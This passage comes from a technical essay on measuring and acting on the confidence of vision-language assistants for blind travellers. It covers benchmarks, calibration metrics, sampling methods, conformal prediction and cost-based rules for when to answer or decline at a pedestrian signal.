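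It is also useful to run every question with and without its picture, because any specific answer given without the picture is a guess. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) did this with 4,751 questions and five models. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without the image and to 38% with it. The researchers didn't count empty replies as abstentions. Counting them would have made a model that often produced no output look careful. A maker could run the same check on a vision assistant by covering the lens and asking whether the floor is clear.

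Models may contain more information about their limits than their answers convey. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which includes Gemini 3.1 Pro among its models, concludes that vision-language models encode restraint internally but fail to express it. If so, a better way of detecting a model's uncertainty could help even when its ordinary replies show none.

### Questions and directions on the move

EgoBlind comes closer to travel, with 5,311 questions about 1,329 clips from videos that blind and visually impaired people filmed while they shopped, cooked or found their way through town. The researchers took 541 questions from the videos. GPT-4o generated most of the rest, and sighted people checked and usually rewrote them. The researchers also had 111 blind volunteers rate a sample for relevance and add about 300 questions of their own. The reference answer to roughly a tenth of the questions is "I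 do not know", and the researchers kept these to see whether models would decline to answer.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 16 models, at 59.3%, while the students scored 87.4%. It scored 52.6% on navigation questions, compared with the students' 83.1%, and 58.8% on safety questions, compared with their 91.9%.

Some failures occurred when the user's question rested on a mistaken premise. A blind man standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. No model told him he was already on it. Some answered that they didn't know, and others suggested walking straight on or taking a boat. A test set for blind travellers should include such questions, because people who can't see their surroundings will sometimes be wrong about them.

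A model can earn credit on the safety score for the kind of judgement that human interpreters decline to make. One sample question is "Is it safe to cross the street now?", and some reference answers give a verdict based only on what the camera shows. The score also mixes these verdicts with plain observations about obstacles, and a maker would want to count the two separately.

In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested older models on staged photos from a fixed camera, asking each model the same question about the same photo 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted three chairs correctly every time in one arrangement and wrongly every time in another. In 95 of 100 attempts, GPT-4o recognised that a laptop and a backpack meant a seat was taken, but it did so in only 7 of 100 when the bag hung off the chair and the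 laptop stood differently. Because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, a maker learns more from testing a hundred different scenes than from testing one scene a hundred times.

The same researchers asked five models to guide a user to an empty chair and had two people grade the directions. GPT-4o identified the right destination in 81% of its outputs, gave a good route in 92% and dealt with obstacles correctly in 84%. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 30%, 13% and 64%. About one in six of GPT-4o's sets of directions failed on obstacles, although the rooms were well lit and nothing in them was moving.

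More recently, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested newer but small models in *VLAN*. They turned videos of real places into editable three-dimensional scenes, added obstacles, and labelled each route as passable, passable with a detour, high-risk or blocked. The labels depend on the traveller, because a low barrier that a humanoid robot can avoid may be a high risk for a blind person. For blind users, a model had to give distances in steps and directions by the clock face, communicate the risk, and not send the user down a blocked route. An answer passed only if it met every requirement.

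The best of seven open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed 43.6% of the time, and the worst passed 11.8%. A failed answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because the requirements include style. But directions can sound just like a mobility instructor's and still be wrong about the route. Molmo2-8B's directions were the most similar overall to the reference instructions, yet only 13.1% of them passed.

These tests score answers to questions and requests, whereas Liu and colleagues tested unprompted warnings. EgoBlind, VLAN and the chair experiments check whether the model's answers are correct but don't compare its accuracy with its stated confidence, so none measures calibration.

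### Comparing confidence with results

However a system arrives at its confidence, whether by asking the model for a number or by comparing repeated answers, a maker can check that confidence against results. The simplest tool is a reliability table. It groups the test answers by stated confidence and shows how many in each group were right. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at two levels of confidence:

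| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 400 | 260 | 65% | 5 points |

A user who relied on the 95% figure would expect 30 wrong answers among the 600 and would get 90.

Expected calibration error condenses the table into one number. It takes the size of the gap in each group, ignoring whether confidence was too high or too low, and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

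(600/1,000 × 0.10) + (400/1,000 × 0.05) = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

On average, the stated confidence is off by 8 percentage points. This figure depends partly on how the maker draws the groups. It is also too high in small samples, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error. With 400 answers, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of about 5 points either way, so the gap in the second row is close to what chance alone could produce. The 10-point gap in the first row is well outside its margin of about 3 points.

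A system can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. The system in the table was right 770 times out of 1,000. If it attached "77%" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

The Brier score penalises this. For each answer, it takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and squares it. The score is the average of those squares, and lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025. For the system in the table, the calculation is:

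(510 × 0.0025 + 90 × 0.9025 + 260 × 0.09 + 140 × 0.49) / 1,000 = 0.1745

The system that always states 77% scores 0.1771, only slightly worse than the original system. The original would score 0.1675 if it stated 85% and 65%, matching its real accuracy. Its overconfidence therefore cancels most of the benefit of giving higher confidence to the answers that are more often right.

A third measure, the error rate against the share of questions answered, shows a maker whether declining to answer would help. If the system in the table answers everything, 23% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only when it states 95% confidence, it answers 60% of the questions and 15% of those answers are wrong. With more levels of confidence, these points form a curve. Errors fall steeply as the system answers fewer questions if its confidence is reliably lower on wrong answers. If the curve is flat, declining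 gives the user fewer answers without making the remaining ones safer.

The diary study gives one point on such a curve. GPT-4o answered 85% of the answerable questions, and 26% of its answers contained something false. Since it declined mostly because of the subject rather than the evidence, more refusals of the same kind probably wouldn't have reduced that 26% much.

### What an average hides

An assistant can look perfectly calibrated overall and still be overconfident in the dark. Suppose it states 95% confidence for each of 1,000 answers and gets 950 right. It gets 882 right (98%) on the 900 pictures taken in daylight, but only 68 right on the 100 taken in the dark. The overall figure hides the problem because 95% accuracy would mean 27 fewer correct answers in daylight and 27 more in the dark, so the two errors cancel out.

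Accuracy and calibration can also be misleading when a hazard is rare. If 2% of test pictures show stairs going down, a system that always answers "no stairs" with 98% confidence is 98% accurate and has zero calibration error, but it misses every staircase. For each hazard, developers have to report the miss rate among pictures that contain it and the false alarm rate among pictures that don't.

EgoBlind shows how a small drop in overall accuracy can hide a larger drop on safety questions. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a single frame from the moment of the question instead of frames sampled from the video, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 58.8% to 52.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 57.8% to 49.4%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, because slight gains on other questions, such as reading text, partly offset the loss. A developer who saw only the overall figure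 might accept that drop for a faster and cheaper assistant.

A model can also improve overall while getting worse at some tasks. Extra training on EgoBlind's data raised the overall accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL from 45.5% to 50.2% and its safety score from 48.5% to 65.8%, but its score on using tools and appliances fell from 51.0% to 36.2%. After any change to the model, its instructions or the way it samples video, a maker should repeat the test for each hazard separately.

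Evaluations should report results for darkness, rain and blur separately, because a system may lower its confidence properly for one and not for another. Each affects the image differently. Darkness can erase the contrast at a stair edge. Rain puts drops on the lens and reflections on the road, so a red signal can appear in a puddle, away from its real position. Blur from walking obscures small, distant objects, such as a pedestrian signal, before it obscures a wall.

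Existing tests include few scenes in bad weather. VLAN was designed for variety, and 251 of its 1,000 scenes are at night, but only 42 are rainy. If its 100 test scenes have the same mix, about four of them show rain. Hu and colleagues can edit their scenes, and an assistant's maker could use similar methods to produce more scenes with bad weather, but would have to confirm the results on real streets. When Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 30 real routes, its average success in giving spoken-style directions to humanoid robots, blind users and wheelchair users fell from 30.6% to 20.0%.

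### How many trials a rare error needs

A maker who splits results by hazard and condition soon runs short of pictures. If an assistant's true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a spotless test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, the maker sets this chance to 5%. For 3,000 trials:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

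If an assistant gives 3,000 correct answers in a row, its error rate is probably below about 0.1%, though not necessarily zero. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, which gives 1% for 300 trials and 0.01% for 30,000. A single error raises the bound for 3,000 trials to about 0.16%, and the maker would then need roughly 4,750 trials in total, with no second error, to get back to 0.1%.

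Whether a 0.1% error rate is good enough depends on how many people use the assistant and how often. Someone who asks about stairs ten times a day would get a wrong answer about once in a hundred days. Ten thousand such users would get about a hundred wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, because users would find the edge with their canes, but the maker should estimate the number of wrong answers before release.

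Each of the 3,000 trials used to bound the miss rate must contain the hazard, so 3,000 pictures of station floors, 60 of which show a staircase, provide only 60 trials. Testing the six situations in the earlier table in clear daylight, darkness, rain and blur gives 24 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, that would take 72,000 pictures. At 300 each, it would take 7,200, but even if the assistant made no mistakes, the maker could claim only that each error rate is probably below 1%.

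The trials also have to be independent, which pictures from the same place are not. Li and colleagues graded 390 sets of directions per model, but these came from 13 scenes. If a model fails in the same way each time it is given a scene, 13 is the more accurate sample size, and a model that made no errors across 13 scenes could still plausibly have an error rate of about 21%.

Statisticians correct for partial repetition by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pictures per place and *r* is the correlation between errors at the same place, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, 3,000 pictures of 300 staircases, ten of each, are worth about 545 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors then rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Photographing more staircases would help the maker far more than photographing the same ones from new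 angles.

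## Obtaining a confidence estimate from the model

Testing measures a system's average error rate, but a user at the top of a staircase has to decide how far to trust one answer. The system therefore needs a confidence value for each answer. Vision-language models don't supply a dependable one, so developers have to estimate it, and every method misses some kinds of error.

Researchers often compare the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A method can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one.

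### Reading token probabilities

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it answers "stairs" after giving that token a probability of 92%, the developer can use 92% as the confidence. For longer answers, the developer can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or take the lowest one. This adds no delay because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but the developer needs access to them.

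Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested the method on two small open models. The models chose from four options to identify the food in each of 100 photos, which Ferdous degraded with blur, glare, darkness, compression, tilt and low resolution. The average token probability had a ranking score above 0.9 in most conditions for Qwen2-VL-2B, but the scores for SmolVLM were lower and more erratic.

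Both failed on dark, noisy images. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the level of guessing. Its average token probability fell by only 6 points, and the ranking score dropped to 0.62, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

Fog has a similar effect. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photos and asked five small models to identify a boxed object from four options. With visibility under 2 metres, all five were guessing, but four still had an average token-based confidence between 68% and 84%. On the murkier images, which included simulated underwater scenes, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time when their confidence was 90% or more. The distances are approximate because the researchers estimated the depth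 of each scene.

The same study found that the strongest fog setting in a widely used image-corruption toolkit corresponds to about 55 metres of visibility, where the models were almost as accurate as in clear air. Accuracy collapsed at around 12 to 16 metres, so a maker who relied on the toolkit would wrongly conclude that fog hardly affects accuracy.

The model's "temperature" setting when a developer reads the probabilities also matters. Products often keep it low, which makes answers less random by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On short answers, a measure of how widely the probabilities were spread had a ranking score of 0.62 at the usual low temperature. Running the model a second time at a higher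 temperature, just to measure uncertainty, raised the score to 0.75. On long answers the score was only 0.57, because whether a paragraph is right seldom depends on one token.

A variant works better on longer answers. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This requires running the model one extra time. The variant's average ranking score rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, so it suits a model on a server better than one small enough to fit on a phone.

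### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the answer, but the numbers are often close to useless. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, 81% of the readable numbers were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and about a tenth of the responses contained no readable number. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 of Ferdous's conditions, including the dark photos on which it was guessing.

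A more explicit instruction didn't help. Fauzan and Surya told two models to give a low number if the image was too unclear. In the thickest fog, one model's average stated confidence was 96% with this instruction and 90% without it.

Some larger models do much better. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration error of stated confidence on college-level questions about images. The error was 0.321 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.047 for its o3, which can work with the image as part of its reasoning. On three kinds of question about videos, GPT-4.1's error ranged from 0.225 to 0.549 and o3's from 0.051 to 0.092. But o3's error was 0.242 on one set of visual mathematics problems, so good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

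*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 text questions and still found large differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

Neither of these studies used dark or blurred photos, but an older one, *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with added noise, blur and compression. All three models were overconfident in most of the experiments, and their calibration generally worsened as image quality fell. These models are obsolete, but the result is a good reason to test a current model on bad photos before trusting its stated confidence. Some developers can also retrain their model. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language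 Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that training on images with varying degrees of visual ambiguity substantially improved the calibration of stated confidence.

Giving the model an explicit way to decline can work better than asking for a number. Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of about 8 metres, four of the five models had answered only 31% to 41% of the questions correctly without this option, and they chose it 85% to 97% of the time once it was available. The wording mattered for one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, which declined 85% of the time with that option but only 53% with "I don't know". The fifth model also chose the longer option on 96% of the clear photos, so its refusals were worthless as a signal.

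The option to decline failed on yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the boxed object was a bus, for example, the same four models declined at most 10% of the time at 8 metres. In the thickest fog they almost always answered "No", with token-based confidence above 90%. "Are there stairs ahead?" is also a yes-or-no question, and a false "No" is the most dangerous answer a blind user could get to it. A developer could have the system rephrase this as "What is on the ground ahead?" before it reaches the model, include "too unclear to tell" among the choices, and test whether that reduces false reassurance.

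### Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

If a model gives different answers to the same question about the same photo, at least some of them are wrong. To use this, the developer runs the model perhaps ten times with some randomness. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, so that "stairs going down" and "a descending staircase" count as one answer. The developer measures how spread out the groups are with a quantity called semantic entropy, where *p* is each group's share of the answers:

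H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If seven of ten answers mean stairs, two mean a ramp and one means a dark mat, the entropy H is 0.80. If all ten mean stairs, H is 0. The developer can also use the largest group's share, 70% in the first example, as a rough confidence and check it against labelled examples.

This takes eleven runs of the model, ten for the samples and one for the original answer, plus the grouping. A server can do most of the runs at once, but a phone would probably have to do them one after another while the user walked several metres. In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the best method of this type had an average ranking score of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence.

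Sampling tends to work less well when the possible answers are few and short, as they are for a pedestrian signal. On multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into an average of only 1.4 to 2.3 groups, because the models mostly gave the same answers. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that this also happens with misleading images, when a model has settled on a wrong interpretation of the picture and repeats it across samples.

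They therefore added a little visual noise to the photo before each sample and left the question unchanged. On one general test, this and a better way of comparing the groups raised Qwen2.5-VL's ranking score from 0.702 to 0.783. On a set that included deliberately misleading images, the score rose from 0.535 to 0.650, which is still poor.

Rewording the question produces more varied answers, but Ta and colleagues showed that much of this variation comes from the wording and not from ambiguity in the picture. When users reword a question to check an answer, as Tang's co-author did with his radiator, the answer may change only because the model is sensitive to phrasing.

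### Why nine answers can agree and all be wrong

Suppose low sun washes out the red hand on a pedestrian signal, so that the lit panel looks like a walking figure. The system samples nine answers, and all nine are "walk". These answers aren't independent, because they all come from the same washed-out photo and the glare can make them all wrong at once. Statisticians call this correlated error. If such glare affects 2% of photos, a unanimous answer will be wrong about 2% of the time, even if the system takes ninety samples instead of nine.

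Using different models helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the errors of 17 vision-language models from eight families on three tests. On the largest test, the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent ones. The average correlation between errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Under the earlier correction for repeated pictures, nine models with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and nine with a correlation of 0.53 to about 1.7. On 2.5% of the questions in the largest test, the best single model was right but the majority outvoted it.

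Two models can agree on a wrong answer, and better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two language models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also found that more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

Vision-language models also share a tendency to ignore parts of the picture. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region that a question was about and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. Across six models and three tests, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the examples, and these tended to be the same examples for different models. In six cases shown in the paper, three models all gave wrong answers with over 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant object made almost no difference.

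A developer could turn this into a check by blurring the signal and asking again. If the answer is still "walk", the model may not have used the signal at all. But the check isn't reliable enough to use alone. Ordinary token probabilities detected errors better in 10 of Zhang's 18 combinations of model and test. In some combinations, the examples least sensitive to blur had fewer errors.

Agreement between models is still informative when most of them can do the task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had commercial models read the direction of symbols on eye charts, and how often a model agreed with the majority matched its accuracy almost exactly. Agreement was less trustworthy on a chart where every symbol pointed right, because the models shared a bias towards answering "right" and could have agreed without reading the chart.

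Disagreement between models is more useful to a vision assistant than agreement. If two models read a signal differently, at least one is wrong, so the assistant's confidence should fall, but if they agree, its confidence should rise only a little. *CUSP* (2026) takes several samples from each of several models and groups the samples from all the models by meaning. A developer can then see whether each model gives inconsistent answers or is consistent but contradicts the others.

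### Checking the picture, other frames and other sensors

Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the photo reaches the model, because the model's confidence is least reliable on the worst pictures. Bad photos are common enough to justify this check. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an analysis of 265 photos of medication packages from the VizWiz collection, in which only 46% were legible.

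An image quality check can be fast. Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, built a small blur detector that takes about 7 milliseconds on one processor core. It looks for sharp edges, which blur smears out, and labels each frame sharp, blurred or, if its confidence is below 60%, uncertain. Among frames not labelled uncertain, a slower, 35-millisecond version caught 96% of the blurred ones and almost never mislabelled a sharp one as blurred. But Tran Thanh trained and tested the detector on motion blur from a single collection, so darkness, glare and a smeared lens would need separate work.

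Image quality is also only a rough guide to whether the model can answer. Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 93% of Ferdous's most heavily blurred photos, probably because a plate of food fills the frame. The same blur could make a pedestrian signal on the far kerb unreadable. The developer therefore has to set a separate image-quality limit for each task, and the model can still be wrong for other reasons when a photo is sharp and bright.

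A live video system can also ask the same question about several frames taken over a second or so, and lower its confidence if the answers differ. This delays the response by at least the time between the first frame and the last. The results from Ta and colleagues suggest that this should work better than repeated sampling from one frame, since real camera movement changes the picture more than added noise does. It should help most with blur and passing obstructions, which affect some frames and not others. It should help less if the sun stays behind the signal for the whole second, because every frame then has the same glare. The answers can also differ and still be correct, if the signal changed between frames.

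A second sensor is the best protection against correlated error if it fails for different reasons. A depth sensor measures distance, so it can detect a drop where the camera shows only a dark stripe, or show that a report of "clear floor" is wrong. It can't detect a signal's colour. A map can record that a crossing has a signal, which gives the assistant a reason to look again when the model reports "no signal visible". But maps go out of date, and a phone's position can be far enough off to place the user at the next crossing.

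Research on this comes mostly from robot navigation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined colour images with depth data to build a three-dimensional map that includes estimates of how uncertain each point's position, meaning and appearance are. Simulated agents that used the map reached their destinations about 2 percentage points more often on one standard test. The gain is small, and the agents had a panoramic view and depth data at every step, which a pedestrian with a phone doesn't have.

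### Correcting confidence with temperature scaling

If a system's confidence is consistently too high or too low, the developer can correct it with temperature scaling. A model first computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "walk", 2 for "don't walk" and 0 for "no signal visible". With *T* = 1, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With *T* = 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The developer tries different values of *T* on labelled examples held back from training, and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. Applying it adds no noticeable delay.

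If the model states its confidence as a number, the developer can adjust it by raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. For example, a stated confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Setting *T* to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

The method can't change which answer comes first, so "walk" stays on top in the example even if it is wrong. The results also depend on the examples used to choose *T*. Ferdous used clear photos, on which the model was slightly underconfident, so the best value, 0.5, raised its confidence. This reduced the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear photos but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest photos, where the model was mostly wrong. A developer could choose a separate *T* for dark photos, but if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers there, this would at most lower its confidence in all of them together.

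Seifi and colleagues found the same limit with a more flexible correction. The correction brought every method's calibration error to between 0.11 and 0.13, but giving every answer the average error rate did just as well. Recalibration couldn't improve how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, and the methods still differed in this.

### Conformal prediction on a pedestrian signal

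Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any source of confidence, even a badly calibrated one. For a system that reads a pedestrian signal as "walk", "don't walk" or "no signal visible", the steps are:

1. **Collect held-out examples.** The maker labels 999 photos of crossings that played no part in building the system.
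2. **Score each example.** The score is 1 minus the confidence that the system gave to the correct reading. If the signal showed "don't walk" and the system gave that reading 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means that the system did badly.
3. **Find the cut-off.** The maker sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *n* is 999 and α, the accepted error rate, is 5%, so it is the 950th score. Suppose it is 0.88.
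4. **Build a set for each new photo.** The system keeps every reading whose score would be 0.88 or lower, which means every reading with a confidence of at least 0.12.

| New photo | Walk | Don't walk | No signal visible | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | Don't walk |
| Low sun on the signal | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | Walk, don't walk |
| Lorry partly in the way | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.60 | All three |

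On average, at least 95% of such sets will contain the correct reading. For the photo with low sun, a system that gave only its top answer would have reported "walk", while the set shows that the photo is ambiguous.

The guarantee is an average over all photos, so it can hide failures on dark ones. If 3% of photos are dark, and the set is wrong on all of them but right on 98% of the rest, coverage still reaches 95%. The maker can calculate separate cut-offs for dark photos, or for photos that really show "don't walk", but each cut-off needs its own held-out examples.

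It also requires the new photos to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, as if the held-out photos had been picked at random from all of them. This may not hold in a new city, where signals may use a different symbol, hang at a different height or have a countdown beside them. If the correct reading received a confidence of at least 0.12 on 95% of the photos in the first city but only 80% in the second, coverage there drops to 80%, and nothing in the output shows this. A new camera angle can have the same effect, for example if the maker collected photos at chest height and the user wears the phone on a belt.

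*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to navigation, though its system guides robots and simulated agents, not blind people. The system searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, scores each possible direction. The researchers ran 500 simulated searches, found a successful route in each, and recorded the lowest score along it. They used these scores to calculate a cut-off, which removes directions scoring below 0.06. With the cut-off, the success rate in one set of simulated homes rose from 81% to 86%. In 24 trials with a real robot in two apartments, the number of successes rose from 16 to 20.

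The guarantee was much weaker than a street crossing would need. The system had at least a 70% chance of keeping every step of a successful route in simulation, and at least a 55% chance on the real robot. The guarantee also covers only keeping the successful route among the options, which may still include bad routes that could hurt someone on a pavement.

Chen and colleagues also calibrated the real robot's system in simulation, so, as they acknowledge, its guarantee holds only if real apartments are exchangeable with simulated ones. In their other simulations, lowering the camera from 90 to 45 centimetres reduced the success rate from 86% to 67%. Narrowing its horizontal view from 131 to 69 degrees, roughly that of a phone's main camera held sideways, reduced it to 40%. Success rates don't measure coverage, but a cut-off calculated for one camera position needs checking before anyone relies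 on it in another.

### What remains with a closed model

Many vision assistants send photos to a company's model and get only text back. The developer can't inspect the model's internals, but most of the methods for estimating its confidence still work.

| Method | Added delay | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None, or one more run | Only if the interface returns them |
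| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One more run | Only as a plain "true" or "false", unless the interface returns probabilities |
| Stated number, or an option to decline | A few tokens | Yes |
| Sampling and grouping | About ten more runs, possibly in parallel | Yes, by counting the answers in each group |
| Comparing models | Until the slowest model answers | Yes, but the developer pays for each one |
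| Image quality check | Tens of milliseconds or less | Yes, on the phone |
| Agreement across frames | The time the frames span | Yes |
| Depth sensor or map | Little, if it is already running | Yes, if the phone has it |
| Temperature scaling | None | Yes, on stated numbers |
| Conformal prediction | None once the cut-off is set | Yes, on any score |

Losing token probabilities matters most for short answers. Seifi and colleagues got their best overall results by combining token probabilities for short answers, the true-or-false check for longer ones, and a separate prompt that let the model decline. This combination took three runs and had an average ranking score of 0.79, but it can't run as designed on a model that returns only text.

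Even with full access, no method came close to separating all the right answers from the wrong ones. If a developer accepted errors in 20% of the answers given, the system could answer 51% of the short questions using the best single method, compared with 78% using a perfect ranking.

The vendor of a closed model can also replace it behind the interface, which can invalidate a temperature or a conformal cut-off. A maker should recalculate both after every update and ask the vendor for a fixed version where one is available.

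## Choosing when to answer, ask for another view or refuse

Suppose an assistant calculates a 97% probability that a pedestrian signal shows "walk". Whether it should report this depends on what happens to the user if the report is wrong, and on what she does if the assistant declines to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify some of its inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which the system answers only if the expected loss from its best answer is lower than the loss from declining.

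### The rule at a pedestrian signal

Suppose the signal is lit and the system gives "walk" a probability of *p*. The penalties in the table are invented, and are there only to show how the rule works.

| Response | Cost if the signal shows "walk" | Cost if it shows "don't walk" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000(1 − *p*) |
| "Don't walk" | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

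A wrong "walk" can put the user in front of a car, while a wrong "don't walk" makes her wait for another cycle. Declining costs half as much as a needless wait, on the assumption that she can sometimes settle the question by listening to the traffic. Reporting "walk" is cheaper than declining when:

1,000(1 − *p*) < 0.5, so *p* > 0.9995

Saying "don't walk" has a lower expected loss than declining when the probability of "walk" is below 50%. The assistant should therefore report "don't walk" below 50%, report "walk" only above 99.95%, and decline in between. At 97%, saying "walk" would have an expected loss of 30, which is 60 times the loss from declining.

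A single threshold of 90% for both readings would be too low for "walk" and too high for "don't walk". The assistant would say "walk" when it was 91% sure, with an expected loss of 90. It would also decline to answer when it was 80% sure of "don't walk", although the expected loss from saying so would be only 0.2.

If the assistant couldn't decline to answer, it would minimize expected harm by saying "walk" only when the probability of a walk signal was above about 99.9%, and "don't walk" otherwise, even when "walk" was much more likely. But a user who kept hearing "don't walk" while the parallel traffic surged beside her would soon ignore it, including when it was right.

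The harm from a wrong "walk" report also depends on the street. If the user would catch nine in ten wrong reports by ear, the average harm falls to 100 and the threshold to 99.5%. On an empty street she would catch none. Since the assistant can't easily tell how much she can hear, the higher threshold is the safer default.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. Suppose the system assigns "walk" a probability of 99.96%. The expected loss from saying so is 0.4, slightly less than from declining, so the assistant speaks. If reports at that confidence are right only 99% of the time, the true expected loss is 10, which is 20 times the loss from declining. Few makers would worry about a calibration error of less than one percentage point.

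*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A maker could likewise choose the "walk" threshold from measured results instead of the formula. But to show that the error rate is below 0.05%, the maker would need about 6,000 correct "walk" reports in a row, all from independent crossings.

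A maker without that evidence could release an assistant that reports "don't walk" and otherwise declines to answer. But under these penalties it would decline only when "walk" was the more likely reading, so regular users might learn to take "I can't tell" to mean "walk". Also declining on some doubtful "don't walk" readings would make that inference less reliable. When the probability of "walk" is 40%, for example, declining has an expected penalty only 0.1 higher than reporting "don't walk".

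### Who should set the costs

A company that counts only its own losses will set the cost of declining near zero, because a user who hears "I can't tell" is unlikely to sue. At a cost of 0.01, the threshold for saying "walk" rises to 99.999%, and the assistant says "don't walk" only when the probability of "walk" is below 1%. It would hardly ever tell users what the signal shows, so they would wait longer and miss buses.

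Blind travellers suffer both the injuries and the delays, so they have the best claim to weigh one against the other. A designer could ask them how many needless waits they would accept to avoid one wrong "walk". The table implies a thousand. Their answers will be rough, but the threshold doesn't change much. Treating a wrong "walk" as twice as bad raises it from 99.95% to 99.975%, although this also doubles the amount of testing the maker needs.

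It is harder to decide whether each user should be able to change how the assistant weighs wrong answers against delays and refusals. O&M instructors accept that students tolerate different levels of risk. In a trial of the assistant *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind participants said a fast system that corrects itself was better than a slower one that was more accurate at first. They also liked that they could ask for speed by using urgent language. However, they took part remotely, with ready-made pictures and simulated situations, so a fast wrong answer couldn't hurt them as it could at a kerb, where the user may step off before the correction arrives.

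A reasonable compromise is to let users choose how much delay they will accept for a more reliable answer in tasks such as finding a door, but to set a minimum confidence threshold for "walk" that the maker has tested. The settings should describe results, for example "wrong about once in 2,000 'walk' reports, no answer at three crossings in ten", because users can't tell from a slider marked "confidence" how often the assistant will be wrong or give no answer. Urgent language from the user shouldn't lower the minimum, because a person in a hurry at a kerb is most likely to act immediately on a wrong "walk".

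### Whether another view would help

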